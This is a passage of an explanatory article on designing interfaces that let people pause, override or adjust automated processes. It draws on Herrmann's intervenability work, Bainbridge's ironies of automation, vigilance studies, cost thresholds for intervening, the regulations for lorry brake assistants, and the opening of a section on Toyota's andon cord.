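# Designing for human intervention in highly automated systems: when people should be able to interrupt or alter automated processes

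## What it means to intervene in an automated process

An automated process is a sequence of steps that a technical system carries out without needing human input at each step. Heating controls, warehouse programs that reorder stock, and cars that park themselves all work this way. In a routinised process, such as a monthly payroll run, people carry out the steps by fixed habit or rule, sometimes together with software. Both kinds of process save attention because nobody has to decide what to do each time. Sooner or later, such a process meets an exception, a case that its normal course does not cover. Designers anticipate some exceptions and write rules for them, as when a coffee machine halts and shows a light because its water tank is empty. When an exception is unanticipated, no rule covers it, and the outcome may depend on whether a person can do anything about it.

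An intervention is a deliberate, temporary change that a person makes to a running process in a way the design allows. The idea comes from human-computer interaction research. In *Intervention User Interfaces*, Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) described intervention as a user's action that diverts an automated system from its predefined behaviour during use. They argued that such actions usually meet needs the system cannot foresee, and that a system open to intervention is easier to build because its developers can worry less about every possible exception.

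### Five responses to a process that does not suit the moment

Suppose an office coffee machine brews a preset cup, and one morning an employee wants a weaker one. She has several options:

- Letting it run: she takes the preset cup and drinks it strong.
- Intervening: she turns a knob that adds water to this cup only. The next person gets the preset strength.
- Stopping it completely: she cuts the power in mid-brew. A control that ends a process in this way, so that someone must restart it, is an emergency stop.
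- Reconfiguring it: she changes the preset itself, and every later cup comes out weaker, whoever is drinking.
- Working around it: the machine has no knob, so she starts a second cup and pulls her mug away halfway. A workaround is an intentional departure from the prescribed procedure by a route the design does not provide.

Herrmann (2026) uses the knob in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* to explain why the effect of an intervention should expire. Colleagues share the machine, and each relies on finding it in its usual state. But if almost everybody adds water, the preset is probably wrong, and the repeated intervention is a reason to reconfigure it.

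Stopping an automated process completely can be dangerous when a temporary change would do. Some lorry drivers switch off the brake assistant, a device that prevents rear-end collisions, because it brakes when a car joins the motorway close in front of them. Schmidt and Herrmann attribute regular accidents to drivers who then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on and signals that it has done so. He also expects people to avoid an emergency stop when restarting is slow or costly, and to put up with the process or work around it instead.

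An intervention point is a place in a process where the design lets a person pause, redirect, change or reject what happens next. The intervention interface is the set of displays and controls through which the person notices the need to intervene, acts and hands control back. The coffee machine's knob alone does not meet Herrmann's standard for an intervention interface. A fuller interface would also let the drinker choose whether a change applies to this cup or to all later cups, or recall an earlier setting. An override is an intervention that rejects or replaces the system's output in a single case. In one of Herrmann's examples, maintenance software warns that a pump needs replacing, but the plant operator, who has a spare ready, ignores the warning to see whether the pump lasts.

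Intervenability means that a system gives people the means to intervene successfully. In data protection, the word also means that the people a system affects can object and make corrections.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

An intervention point helps only if someone notices the need for it and knows what to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation undermines both conditions. Most of her material came from industrial process plants, and some came from aircraft cockpits. In her account, designers who regard human operators as unreliable try to remove them by automating whatever they can specify. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them.

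Taking over when something goes wrong depends on practice that the operator of an automated process no longer gets. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so a veteran who has only been watching may now handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. An operator at the controls keeps track of the plant's current state, and manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to learn it. Someone who must act at once lacks this awareness. Bainbridge argued that a takeover calls for more skill than normal operation because it usually comes when something is wrong with the process.

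She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training, and she called this perhaps the final irony.

Later research supports the part of the argument about taking over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. As machines took on more of a task, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse once the automation failed.

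The evidence on fading skill is more mixed. Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera now often use AI software that marks suspected growths. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). They found no significant loss once the software was gone; among experienced doctors, detection of growths of at least 5 mm went from 28.3% to 27.2%. Neither study randomised its doctors,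 and a change in the mix of patients could explain the Polish drop. Doctors in both countries also still steered the instrument themselves, so they got more practice than Bainbridge's operators did.

### Why constant monitoring is a poor answer

Bainbridge thought that the obvious remedy, having someone watch the process all the time, was humanly impossible. She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She relied on experiments by Norman Mackworth, who began in 1943 to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that detection dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly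 afterwards. This decline falls short of Bainbridge's "impossible", and researchers still dispute how much of it comes from watchers perceiving less and how much from their becoming more reluctant to report what they see. The decline can also start sooner. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025), 123 people steered in a driving task while responding to targets, and some measures of attention worsened within a session of about 12 minutes.

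People searching images also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30–40% through rarity alone. Much of this effect occurs because observers demand more evidence before reporting something they seldom expect to see. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the effect mostly to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Both explanations imply that as an automated process becomes more reliable, its remaining failures become harder for a person to catch.

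Even an alert operator may be unable to judge whether an automated system is working correctly. If a computer makes decisions faster and from more data than a person can handle, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and they may be unable to do even that, since the computer was given the job because human judgement was not adequate for it. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms work better, but someone must then notice when the alarm system fails.

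Schmidt and Herrmann add that keeping a person occupied is pointless while the process is doing what its user wants. Herrmann would limit monitoring to particular occasions and times. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, and contends that overseeing them wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

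### When a person should step in

If people cannot watch everything, it matters when they are needed. A designer has to decide, before any case arises, whether to let people step in at all, and the answer can differ from that of a person deciding whether to step in on a single case.

For the person, let p be the chance that the automated course is wrong. Let L be the loss that stepping in avoids when it is wrong, and C the cost of stepping in when it was right. Stepping in then gains L with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it pays on average when

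p·L > (1 − p)·C

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p·(C + L) > C, and therefore

p > C/(C + L)

With L = 9 and C = 1, the threshold is 1/10, so a person should step in whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%, even if the automated course is probably right. When the chance of error is 20%, four in five interventions are unnecessary, but the average gain per intervention is still 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. The number of unnecessary interventions is therefore a poor measure of whether people intervene too much.

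Medicine has long used the same rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer and write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the formula above. The risk at which a doctor chooses to treat also implies how they weigh the two possible errors. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a doctor who treats at a 5% risk is in effect judging a missed disease 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of ordering a test first, which corresponds to pausing a process to look more closely.

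Bainbridge's argument applies to both L and C. L is only the loss that this person can still avoid, so it shrinks if he arrives late or is out of practice. C grows if he takes over clumsily and disrupts a process that was running well.

### When a design should provide an intervention point

For the designer, the average value per case of an intervention point is

q·h·L − (1 − q)·f·C − K

Here q is the error rate of the process, h is the share of errors that people catch, and f is the share of correct cases they interfere with. K is the attention and delay that human oversight adds to every case, whether or not anyone intervenes.

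Suppose, with invented figures, that q = 1%, h = 60%, L = 1,000, f = 2%, C = 100 and K = 1. Catching errors gains 0.01 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 6 per case. Disturbing sound cases loses 0.99 × 0.02 × 100, or about 2, and upkeep takes away another 1, so the intervention point is worth about 3 per case.

With these figures, stepping in is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. Someone who knew only that the process errs in 1% of cases should therefore never intervene. The intervention point is worthwhile because people can partly tell bad cases from good ones. In 10,000 cases they would step in 258 times, 60 times rightly and 198 times needlessly, so 23% of their interventions would be right.

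The value drops to roughly zero if people catch 30% of errors instead of 60%, or if the error rate halves. Both can fall together, since the search experiments suggest that h falls as errors become rare. Improving the automation may therefore turn a useful intervention point into a burden, unless the remaining errors are serious enough to make up for their rarity.

Calculations of this kind go back at least to Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), who compared people and machines as failure detectors in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, using their misses and false alarms, the costs of each, and the prior chance of failure. For software that reads financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that human review is justified only if the chance of an error exceeds the chance that one remains after review, plus the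 cost of review divided by the loss from an error. No single confidence threshold can therefore suit every field of a document. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also accounts for the reviewer's own mistakes, and shows that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on the cases sent for review, regardless of which is more accurate overall.

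The value of h also depends on how thoroughly people check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, modelled a worker who decides how long to check a draft. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Establishing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take 352 checked drafts with no errors. Lijo then told an AI reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were. Compared with when it was given the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs in which it missed a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. Human reviewers might behave differently, but the experiment shows how misplaced trust can lower h even when the controls stay the same.

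The formula omits some benefits of intervention, such as keeping people in practice and producing a record that can help identify when a process needs reconfiguring. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them, so a firm may save the upkeep while a customer suffers the error. The rights of the people affected are left out too. Herrmann discusses welfare fraud detection systems that may wrongly cast suspicion on people who share a characteristic, such as dual citizenship, and argues that humans must be able to veto such decisions. A wrongly suspected claimant may be entitled to have a person reconsider the case even where the value per case is negative. A designer could raise L until the sum was positive, but would then be choosing L based on a view of what the authority owes the claimant.

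## Interfaces built for temporary intervention

Displays and controls partly determine how many errors people catch, how often they disturb a sound process, and how much attention this takes. Herrmann, who studies work and information technology at Ruhr University Bochum, has been developing a proposal for such displays and controls since 1992. Under the current version, designers would treat intervenability as a requirement from the outset, so that people have a better option than switching a process off when it does not suit the situation.

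### From improvised use to a design requirement

Herrmann called the earliest version "intervening use". It concerned ordinary interactive software, whose designers plan a sequence of steps for each task. *From Interaction to Intervention* (Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, 2018) quotes the 1992 definition, in which a user intervenes by reaching a planned goal through an unplanned sequence, or by pursuing a goal the designers never considered. Intervening use was partly meant to let users explore and find their own ways of working, provided they could immediately see the effect of each step and undo it.

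In 1992 users had to improvise with a program's regular features. Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling (2019) point out in *Intervention and EUD* that Schmidt and Herrmann instead called in 2017 for research into interfaces designed for intervention. Schmidt and Herrmann also extended the idea to automated processes, which run without any dialogue between user and program. Intervention, which had resembled a workaround, became something the design supports. According to Herrmann and colleagues, interventions are still like workarounds in that the designer cannot know what people will use the controls for.

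The 2018 paper extended the idea to organisations. Routines such as settling an insurance claim involve people as well as machines, so someone who wants to divert one may need to contact an employee rather than press a button. Direct access to a person with the authority to act then serves the same purpose as a keyboard shortcut. Herrmann's chapter on intervenability, a preprint of July 2026, widened the scope again to include decisions on individual cases, such as whether a warehouse reorders an item. The chapter cites web pages that he consulted in February 2024, so its description of existing technology probably predates the preprint.

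### Three ways of parking a car

Schmidt and Herrmann define granularity of control as the number of actions a person needs to get the desired effect from a system. In their parking example, the driver of a conventional car assesses the situation and corrects the steering, accelerator or brake every 100 to 500 milliseconds, so a 30-second manoeuvre would take between 60 and 300 corrections. With parking assistance, the driver performs two actions, choosing a space and starting the procedure. In an autonomous car, the driver gets out, and the car finds a space and parks.

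An intervention temporarily gives the driver back finer control. In one of Herrmann's examples, a driver sees a group of small children approaching and halts the automatic parking until they have passed. In another, the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver could take the wheel and park the car herself, or leave the steering to the car but have it turn farther from the obstacle just this once. She could also press a button each time the car should turn, or stand between the car and the tree so that the car's sensors register an obstacle.

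These options act at different stages, on what the car senses, decides or does. To choose among them, the driver needs some idea of why the car is heading for the soil. A camera may be dirty, or the car may be unable to recognise soil that it should avoid. Herrmann therefore wants the system to explain its behaviour. His last option is an intervention only if the designers have designed the car to recognise a person standing there as an instruction, and to remember it after she steps aside. Otherwise it is a workaround in which she tricks the car's sensors at some risk to herself.

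### Six principles for the interface

To arrive at design principles, Schmidt and Herrmann went through eight "golden rules" of interface design by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and considered what becomes of each when software does most of the work. Shneiderman's advice to give frequent users shortcuts, for instance, loses much of its point once automation has taken over the frequent actions. What remains useful is a shortcut for starting an intervention. They ended with six principles:

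- Expectability and predictability: the designer should make sure that automated behaviour does not surprise users and that they understand how it develops. If an autonomous car leaves its usual route, the passenger should be able to find out why.
- Communicating options for intervention: users should be able to see, without the display intruding on them, what they can change at the moment.
- Exploration of interventions: people should be able to try an intervention safely, for instance in a simulation or with a preview of what the system will do next.
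- Easy reversal: there should be simple ways to reverse the effects of the automation and of the intervention itself. Nobody can unbrew a cup of coffee, so the designer may have to reverse an action's consequences rather than the action.
- Minimising required attention: the system should demand as little attention as possible while it runs normally.
- Communicating how control is shared: the interface should make clear who is responsible for what, and who or what is actually in control.

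The last principle is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the passenger of an autonomous car presses the accelerator to go faster and then lifts her foot. Lifting it has one clear meaning in a conventional car, but Schmidt and Herrmann note that here she might want the car either to slow down or to go back to choosing its own speed.

Some of the principles also conflict. Schmidt and Herrmann describe a feedback dilemma in which people want automated surroundings to be calm but rely on feedback to notice unexpected behaviour. Notifying residents of every adjustment to their heating and blinds defeats the purpose of automating them, but without any feedback, residents may not discover a heating problem until they get cold.

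None of the six principles requires an intervention to be temporary, although the rest of the proposal depends on it. Schmidt and Herrmann discuss limited duration elsewhere in their article, for instance under Shneiderman's rule that a dialogue should reach a clear end, but do not make it a principle. Herrmann's chapter adds this requirement. It also requires that everyone affected can tell when an intervention begins and ends, that people can end it quickly, and that the system documents it so that they can later judge whether it was appropriate.

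### Six levels of intervention

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels of mental effort, determined by how much planning they require. This follows action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, make plans and use feedback. Each level has one form for continuous real-time control, as in driving, and another for decisions about separate cases, as in purchasing.

| Level | What the person does | Example in real-time control | Example in case-by-case decisions |
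|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process and lets it resume later | Halting automatic parking until children have passed | Delaying a single order of goods until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Takes over detailed control, or changes one outcome | Driving by hand until a construction site is behind the car | Entering data on the special requirements of an emergency |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the present situation | Reducing speed through a scenic landscape | Entering rules under which certain goods no longer get priority delivery |
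| 4 | Makes such a change in order to explore its effects | Raising an alarm threshold to see whether a heating system then stops giving a needless warning | Making a route planner avoid one route to see whether rush-hour transport gets faster |
| 5 | Makes a change that takes effect over a future period | Cutting back a watering system for some days | Delaying certain types of order until a supplier has updated its warranties |
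| 6 | Changes several linked processes or cases, allowing for side effects | Postponing several energy-hungry household processes until the sun is back | Holding an order until a court decides a precedent, although other deliveries depend on it |

One person can move through several levels while dealing with the same problem. The plant operator who ignores a warning about a failing pump is at level 1. If she raises the pressure threshold so that the warning stops for now, she has reached level 3. She may then look up past failures that the software correctly predicted and check whether it would still have predicted them with the higher threshold. That is level 4, because she is using the intervention to learn how reliable the system is.

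The boundaries between levels are less firm than they appear in the table. Herrmann counts a short command such as "slow down" as level 2, yet he puts reducing speed for the scenery at level 3. The rule about priority goods has no stated end, which makes it look like a reconfiguration. Difficulty also depends on more than planning. Taking the wheel at speed (level 2) may well strain a driver more than cutting back the garden sprinklers for a week (level 5). Herrmann says he derived the levels by analysis, without his own experiments, so their order is a hypothesis about effort. They are more useful as a checklist, since a designer who has provided only a pause button can use them to see what else people might need.

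### Suspending a lorry's emergency brake

Herrmann and his co-authors' most frequent example is the lorry's brake assistant. Seiniger's *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles* (2021) reports that such systems typically brake one to two seconds before a calculated crash if the driver has not reacted. The driver can always overrule them, because the calculation may be wrong. Overruling cancels only one braking, so a driver who expects a series of false alarms is more likely to switch the assistant off and may then forget to switch it back on. IGARR's *Draft change to the UN Regulation No. 131* (2022) reports that rear-end collisions involving heavy vehicles killed more than 1,000 people in six European countries between 2016 and 2018. In more than half of the cases, the heavy vehicle hit one that was stationary or had just stopped. These figures cover lorries with the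 assistant on as well as off, so they indicate the scale of the problem but not how much harm results from drivers forgetting to switch it back on.

Herrmann and colleagues propose a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time. The assistant would stay active in the background, and the button would log each use. Users could not deactivate the assistant permanently and would find it difficult to press the button repeatedly.

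Governments and manufacturers negotiating vehicle rules at the United Nations have argued about the same problem, mainly about what should turn the assistant back on. In 2017 Germany proposed that drivers should be able to switch it off only below 30 km/h and that it should reactivate automatically above that speed, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The manufacturers' association OICA countered with reactivation after 15 minutes of continuous operation above 70 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131*. By February 2022 a draft required reactivation 15 minutes after the assistant was switched off, as IGARR reported. The discussion was still going on that September, when GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131* (2022) recorded proposals about turning the assistant back on when the engine restarts.

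Each of these conditions has a different weakness. The German proposal would prevent drivers from suspending the assistant at motorway speed, which is when Herrmann's drivers want to suspend it. Under OICA's proposal, the assistant could remain off in heavy traffic, where vehicles keep stopping, because a lorry might not stay above 70 km/h for 15 minutes. A plain 15-minute timer avoids both problems, but a lorry at 80 km/h travels 20 km in that time, much farther than the distance needed to pass one slip road.

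The length of the timer matters because people may come to rely on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver needs the assistant off for one minute and has four more hours to drive. If a share g of drivers forget an ordinary switch, the average time without protection is

240g + 1·(1 − g) minutes

If every driver lets a 15-minute button run out, each use leaves 15 minutes without protection. The button is then safer than the switch only if more than about 6% of drivers using the switch forget to turn protection back on. For a two-minute button, the threshold is about 0.4%. If the drivers who would have remembered the switch also end the suspension themselves, the button is safer at any rate of forgetting. Herrmann's requirement that people can end an intervention quickly therefore matters even when a timer will end it for them.

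### From repeated intervention to reconfiguration

Herrmann takes a driver pressing the button at every motorway access as a sign that the assistant needs reconfiguring. Software could use map data to recognise such places, suppress the assistant there and give a clear warning in the cabin. He sees no need for a lasting change in rare cases. Someone who parks beside an unprotected tree once can just intervene, but someone who parks there every day, near home, would do better with a new setting.

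In their work on smart homes, Herrmann and colleagues use the "party button" found on many central heating systems as an example. It keeps the house warm for one night, and the usual schedule returns the next day. A household that presses it several times a week all year round should change the schedule. The button can then bring back the old schedule for an exceptional evening. People can also adjust the intervention itself, such as how long the button keeps the heating on.

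Counting interventions does not settle whether a lasting change is worthwhile. Let r be the share of occasions on which people want the alternative setting. Let a be the cost, on those occasions, of having the present setting as the default, and b the cost of having the alternative as the default when the present setting was right. Changing the default pays when

r·a > (1 − r)·b, or r > b/(a + b)

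For the office coffee machine, a and b are about equal, so a simple majority is enough. For the lorry, a is the nuisance of pressing a button or of unnecessary braking, while b includes crashes that the assistant would have prevented. If b is 99 times a, drivers would have to be right to want the assistant off more than 99% of the time. A driver who presses the button at every slip road may never have met the rare case in which the assistant would have prevented a crash. Logs also omit people who put up with the default or work around it.

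*Intervening Interaction* (Herrmann and Nierhoff, 2018) suggests a more cautious way to move from trial to lasting change, based on software that predicts breakdowns from sensor data in a car manufacturer's body assembly plant. Under one of the software's rules, a coolant tube may be kinked if its pressure rises by more than 50%. Because robots differ, a threshold that suits one may produce false warnings on another, but letting every operator change thresholds permanently would be risky. Herrmann and Nierhoff suggest that operators try out a change temporarily while the software checks whether the new threshold would still have produced the past warnings that proved right. This check protects only against kinds of failure that have already occurred.

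Depending on the case, Herrmann allows the system to propose the permanent change, users to make small adjustments themselves, or technicians to carry out larger ones, but he leaves the final decision to people. Those who intervene often should have a say in it. Everyone who uses the system then needs to be told about the change, because a new default can alter what a familiar intervention does.

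The need for intervention can disappear after a first run. *Prompt2Task* (2024) describes an experiment with software that carries out smartphone tasks from written instructions and asks users for help. New tasks needed 0.92 interventions on average, and two-thirds of the requests for help were necessary. When users repeated a task with different wording, the software needed no interventions. However, a process that no longer needs help can still sometimes fail. Unskilled users completed 93.75% of the repeated tasks within ten minutes, slightly less than the 97.91% they completed the first time.

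### Who may intervene, who is told and who reviews it

An intervention button is of little use to employees who fear blame for pressing it. Herrmann expects many workers to reject an AI system's maintenance request only if their organisation's practices protect or even encourage such decisions. He says management should set rules on who may start which intervention and under what conditions, and team leaders should prepare people to intervene and back them when they do. He also mentions having employees decide what they would do before they see the system's proposal, which makes them more likely to question it.

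Herrmann and colleagues are less restrictive in their 2018 paper, writing that intervention should not be reserved for certain roles, since being able to intervene gives everyone in the process a sense of control. The two positions are compatible if everyone can make small, reversible changes and only some people can make changes that affect others. Neither text covers how to separate these two kinds of change.

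Herrmann and colleagues come closest to concrete rules in a smart-home scenario about a sensor that detects when an elderly person has fallen. An alarm starts a chain of events that includes employees of a care service, and because of its liability the service takes the person to a doctor in every case. For a false alarm, the paper sets out four ways of intervening:

- The person enters a five-digit code within one minute, which is possible only once an hour.
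- The person opens an audio and video connection for half an hour, so that an employee of the service can check that all is well.
- A relative or another member of the household enters the code within five to ten minutes.
- A relative calls the service and tries to stop the procedure.

The code and the hourly limit make it harder to silence the alarm carelessly. They also make it harder for someone who is fine but slow with a keypad to silence it. The video connection is easier for that person but more intrusive. In every version, relatives who stop the service's procedure must prove they are entitled to take over responsibility.

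People who rely on a process need to know when someone else intervenes in it. If a teenager's command keeps the blinds down throughout the house until two in the afternoon, relatives who count on daylight to wake them will oversleep. The smart-home paper therefore recommends making interventions visible and, where necessary, negotiable. People outside the household may need to know as well. When a home owner cancels a burglar alarm, Herrmann wants the security service to be able to verify that a resident did it.

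For riskier processes, Herrmann and colleagues suggest requiring two people to start an intervention but only one to end it. Suppose each person independently recognises 80% of errors and wrongly objects to 10% of sound cases. Together they would catch 64% of errors but interfere with only 1% of sound cases. If 1% of cases contain an error, a caught error saves 1,000 and a needless intervention costs 100, one person acting alone loses about 2 per case on average, before upkeep, while the pair gains about 5. Real colleagues influence each other, so the benefit would be smaller. The rule also takes time and relies on the automated course being the safer one, so it would be a poor choice for a machine that is about to injure somebody. It would also be impractical for a lorry driver, who usually has nobody else in the cab.

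Herrmann proposes that, after an intervention, employees note their reasons in the system and discuss the intervention with their teams and supervisors. Management would assess whether it was reasonable, whether the process returns too late or too soon, and whether the same intervention keeps recurring. These records can be sensitive. Herrmann and colleagues warn that in smart homes, the data someone chooses to withhold or delete may reveal more than ordinary usage data. At work, people could go back to unlogged workarounds if managers use the log to find fault.

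### When automatic resumption is dangerous

Herrmann says that users cannot forget to switch back after an intervention, because the automated process resumes after a certain time or event. However, a timer only measures how long ago somebody intervened, so the process may resume while the reason for intervening still exists. For example, if the pause in automatic parking runs out while a child is still behind the car, the car starts moving again.

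Ending a pause when the situation changes can be better than ending it after a set time. When grandchildren play on the floor, someone may switch off a resident's fall detector and forget to turn it on again. Herrmann and colleagues propose pausing the detector for as long as another person is there to look after the resident. The system then has to detect whether the resident is alone, and an error may leave the detector off when it is needed.

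Whether automation should resume by itself or wait for a command depends on which state does less harm when nobody is paying attention. A fall detector or an emergency brake mostly protects people by being on, so it should resume by itself. A car that is about to reverse, or a machine that someone is clearing by hand, is safer at rest and should wait for an explicit command. Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) wrote that automation must resume either after a time span or through an explicit interaction. Neither state is harmless for the lorry, because a brake assistant that resumes in the middle of a merge may brake hard in front of the vehicle behind. A signal shortly before the assistant resumes, with the chance to extend the pause, would help more than a signal afterwards.

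Herrmann's proposal also lets designers configure the system to end an intervention and return to regular use if the intervention might lead to a dangerous situation. This can protect someone who has overlooked a hazard. However, people often intervene because they think the system has misread the situation. If a faulty sensor caused the misreading, the same sensor may cause the system to take back control. The safeguard is more convincing when it uses evidence separate from what the system was already relying on.

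People can also be wrong about whether an automated function is on. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crash-landed at San Francisco in 2013 after the pilot flying unintentionally deactivated automatic airspeed control. A clear signal of each change helps only if somebody notices it. A driver who presses a suspension button twice in quick succession may not know whether he has extended the pause or ended it, unless the display also continuously shows the current state.

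### Whether people notice in time

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that people may not realise in time that something needs changing. The time available varies greatly. A lorry at 80 km/h travels about 22 metres a second, so an assistant that acts one to two seconds before a crash does so in the last 22 to 44 metres. The driver may still override it by reflex, but a suspension button helps only if the driver has anticipated the false alarm. Someone watching a car park itself at walking pace has a little longer. A purchasing manager may have hours if the warehouse system holds an order for review before sending it.

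Bainbridge's objection about lost practice applies here too. Herrmann and colleagues concede that people cannot realistically train for interventions because interventions are exceptional, and that they can therefore be stressful and prone to error. They propose making the effects easy to reverse and providing timely alarms. They add that other vehicles and people in traffic, not just the car itself, could help provide the warning.

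Alarms work best for problems that the designers foresaw. A car can report a dirty camera because somebody programmed it to check for one. It cannot warn that it is about to damage the soil around a tree if its software does not distinguish that soil from a parking space. Unanticipated problems like this are the main argument for intervention, but catching them still depends on a person who happens to be looking and understands what the process is about to do. Previews of the next steps would help more than alarms here, because the viewer can spot a problem that the software cannot detect.

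The difficulty grows with the number of processes. In *Evolution of interaction-free usage in the wake of AI*, Herrmann (2024) predicts that people will mostly use computers without deliberate input and intervene ever more rarely. He describes giving users enough feedback without overtaxing their attention as an unsolved problem, and finds it difficult to imagine suitable mechanisms. For an AI system that sends messages on someone's behalf, he suggests that trusted friends could warn the person when it behaves oddly. Friends might well notice a strange message, but only after it has been delivered.

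### Prototypes and user studies

Herrmann acknowledges that single controls exist, such as the party button, but that nobody has built an interface that systematically combines the different kinds of intervention. He also notes that no empirical study has established what such an interface requires. He considers laboratory experiments difficult because the problems that call for intervention are exceptional and researchers can neither anticipate nor systematically reproduce them.

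This is only partly convincing. In studies of how people take over from failed automation, experimenters plant the failure themselves, since it only has to surprise the participant. Researchers could use a driving simulator to compare an ordinary off switch with buttons that suspend the system for two or 15 minutes, and count the kilometres driven without protection and the needless brakings. Such a test would reveal less about what drivers do after years of habit, or about whether an employer supports them, and Herrmann is right that these questions need studies in real workplaces.

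Smart homes have attracted the most attention, though mainly in theory. The 2019 paper by Herrmann and colleagues analyses scenarios and leaves the design and evaluation of interfaces to future research. Lentzsch and Herrmann (2020) discussed the subject at a workshop on automation in *Intervention User Interfaces for the Smart Home*. Auda, Schneegass and Faltaous (2018) considered household devices one by one in *Control, Intervention, or Autonomy?*, a position paper without user data. They expected heating, lighting and coffee machines to need occasional intervention, but would keep door locks under people's direct or remote control because a mistake could seriously violate privacy. They did not consider sensor faults, one of the most common reasons to intervene.

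Henkel, Haesler and colleagues (2025) gave 48 participants warnings of danger in a laboratory smart home, which responded with one of three levels of automation. Participants preferred more automation during warnings. People may therefore be least inclined to take charge when the stakes are highest, which favours a house that acts first and lets them stop it. However, this preference does not show that they could stop a mistaken response in time.

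Software that operates a phone for its user has come closer to a working intervention interface. *DroidRetriever* (2025) describes a prototype that navigates apps to find information. While it runs, it shows controls that let the user interrupt it and take over, let it resume, save a screenshot or end the run. It also pauses by itself on pages that involve private data or high risk. The controls cover the first two of Herrmann's levels and a complete stop. The prototype waits for the user to tap before it continues, then examines the screen to determine how far the task has progressed, so the user does not have to restore the earlier state.

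Herrmann wants the system to observe interventions in detail so that it can learn from them. The *DroidRetriever* prototype instead records only that an intervention took place, not what the user did, because the user may have been typing a password. The prototype can still count interventions, but its records provide less evidence of what users wanted to change.

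## The stop cord on Toyota's assembly lines

Car assembly is a routine process in which each worker repeats the same steps on every car, usually in about a minute, at a pace set by the conveyor. On Toyota's lines, any worker may intervene by pulling a cord hanging along the line or, in some plants, by pressing a button. Toyota's workers have used this intervention interface for decades, whereas Herrmann's are mostly proposals.

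Pulling the cord usually does not stop the line, although people often say it does. Toyota UK's *Andon* uses the same shorthand, describing the signal as automatically halting production. When a reader pointed out that Toyota's Kentucky plant said otherwise, the company replied that staff have some time to deal with the problem before the line stops.

### What happens after a pull

Toyota described the procedure in an April 1992 booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*. Pulling the cord lights a numbered lamp on a signboard called an andon, after the Japanese word for a paper lantern. The line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the point at the end of one complete job, and stops there. At the Kentucky plant, a tune also alerts the team leader, who finds the station number on the board and goes to help, according to a virtual tour quoted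 in Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*.

According to a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, as reported in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory*, the line stops roughly 5 to 30 seconds after the first pull unless the problem is solved in that time and the team leader pulls the cord again.

One of the Kentucky plant's two assembly lines was running on a 55-second cycle when a Japanese researcher visited in March 1999, according to *操業開始から11年目のトヨタ自動車ケンタッキー工場（TMMK）* (鈴木 [Suzuki], 2019), a research note on the plant's eleventh year. The table shows two cord pulls on a 55-second cycle, with invented timings for the events within it.

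| Seconds after the car arrives | A clip that will not go in | A bolt with a damaged thread |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | The worker pulls the cord, with 30 seconds left | The worker has noticed nothing wrong |
| 33 | The team leader arrives | |
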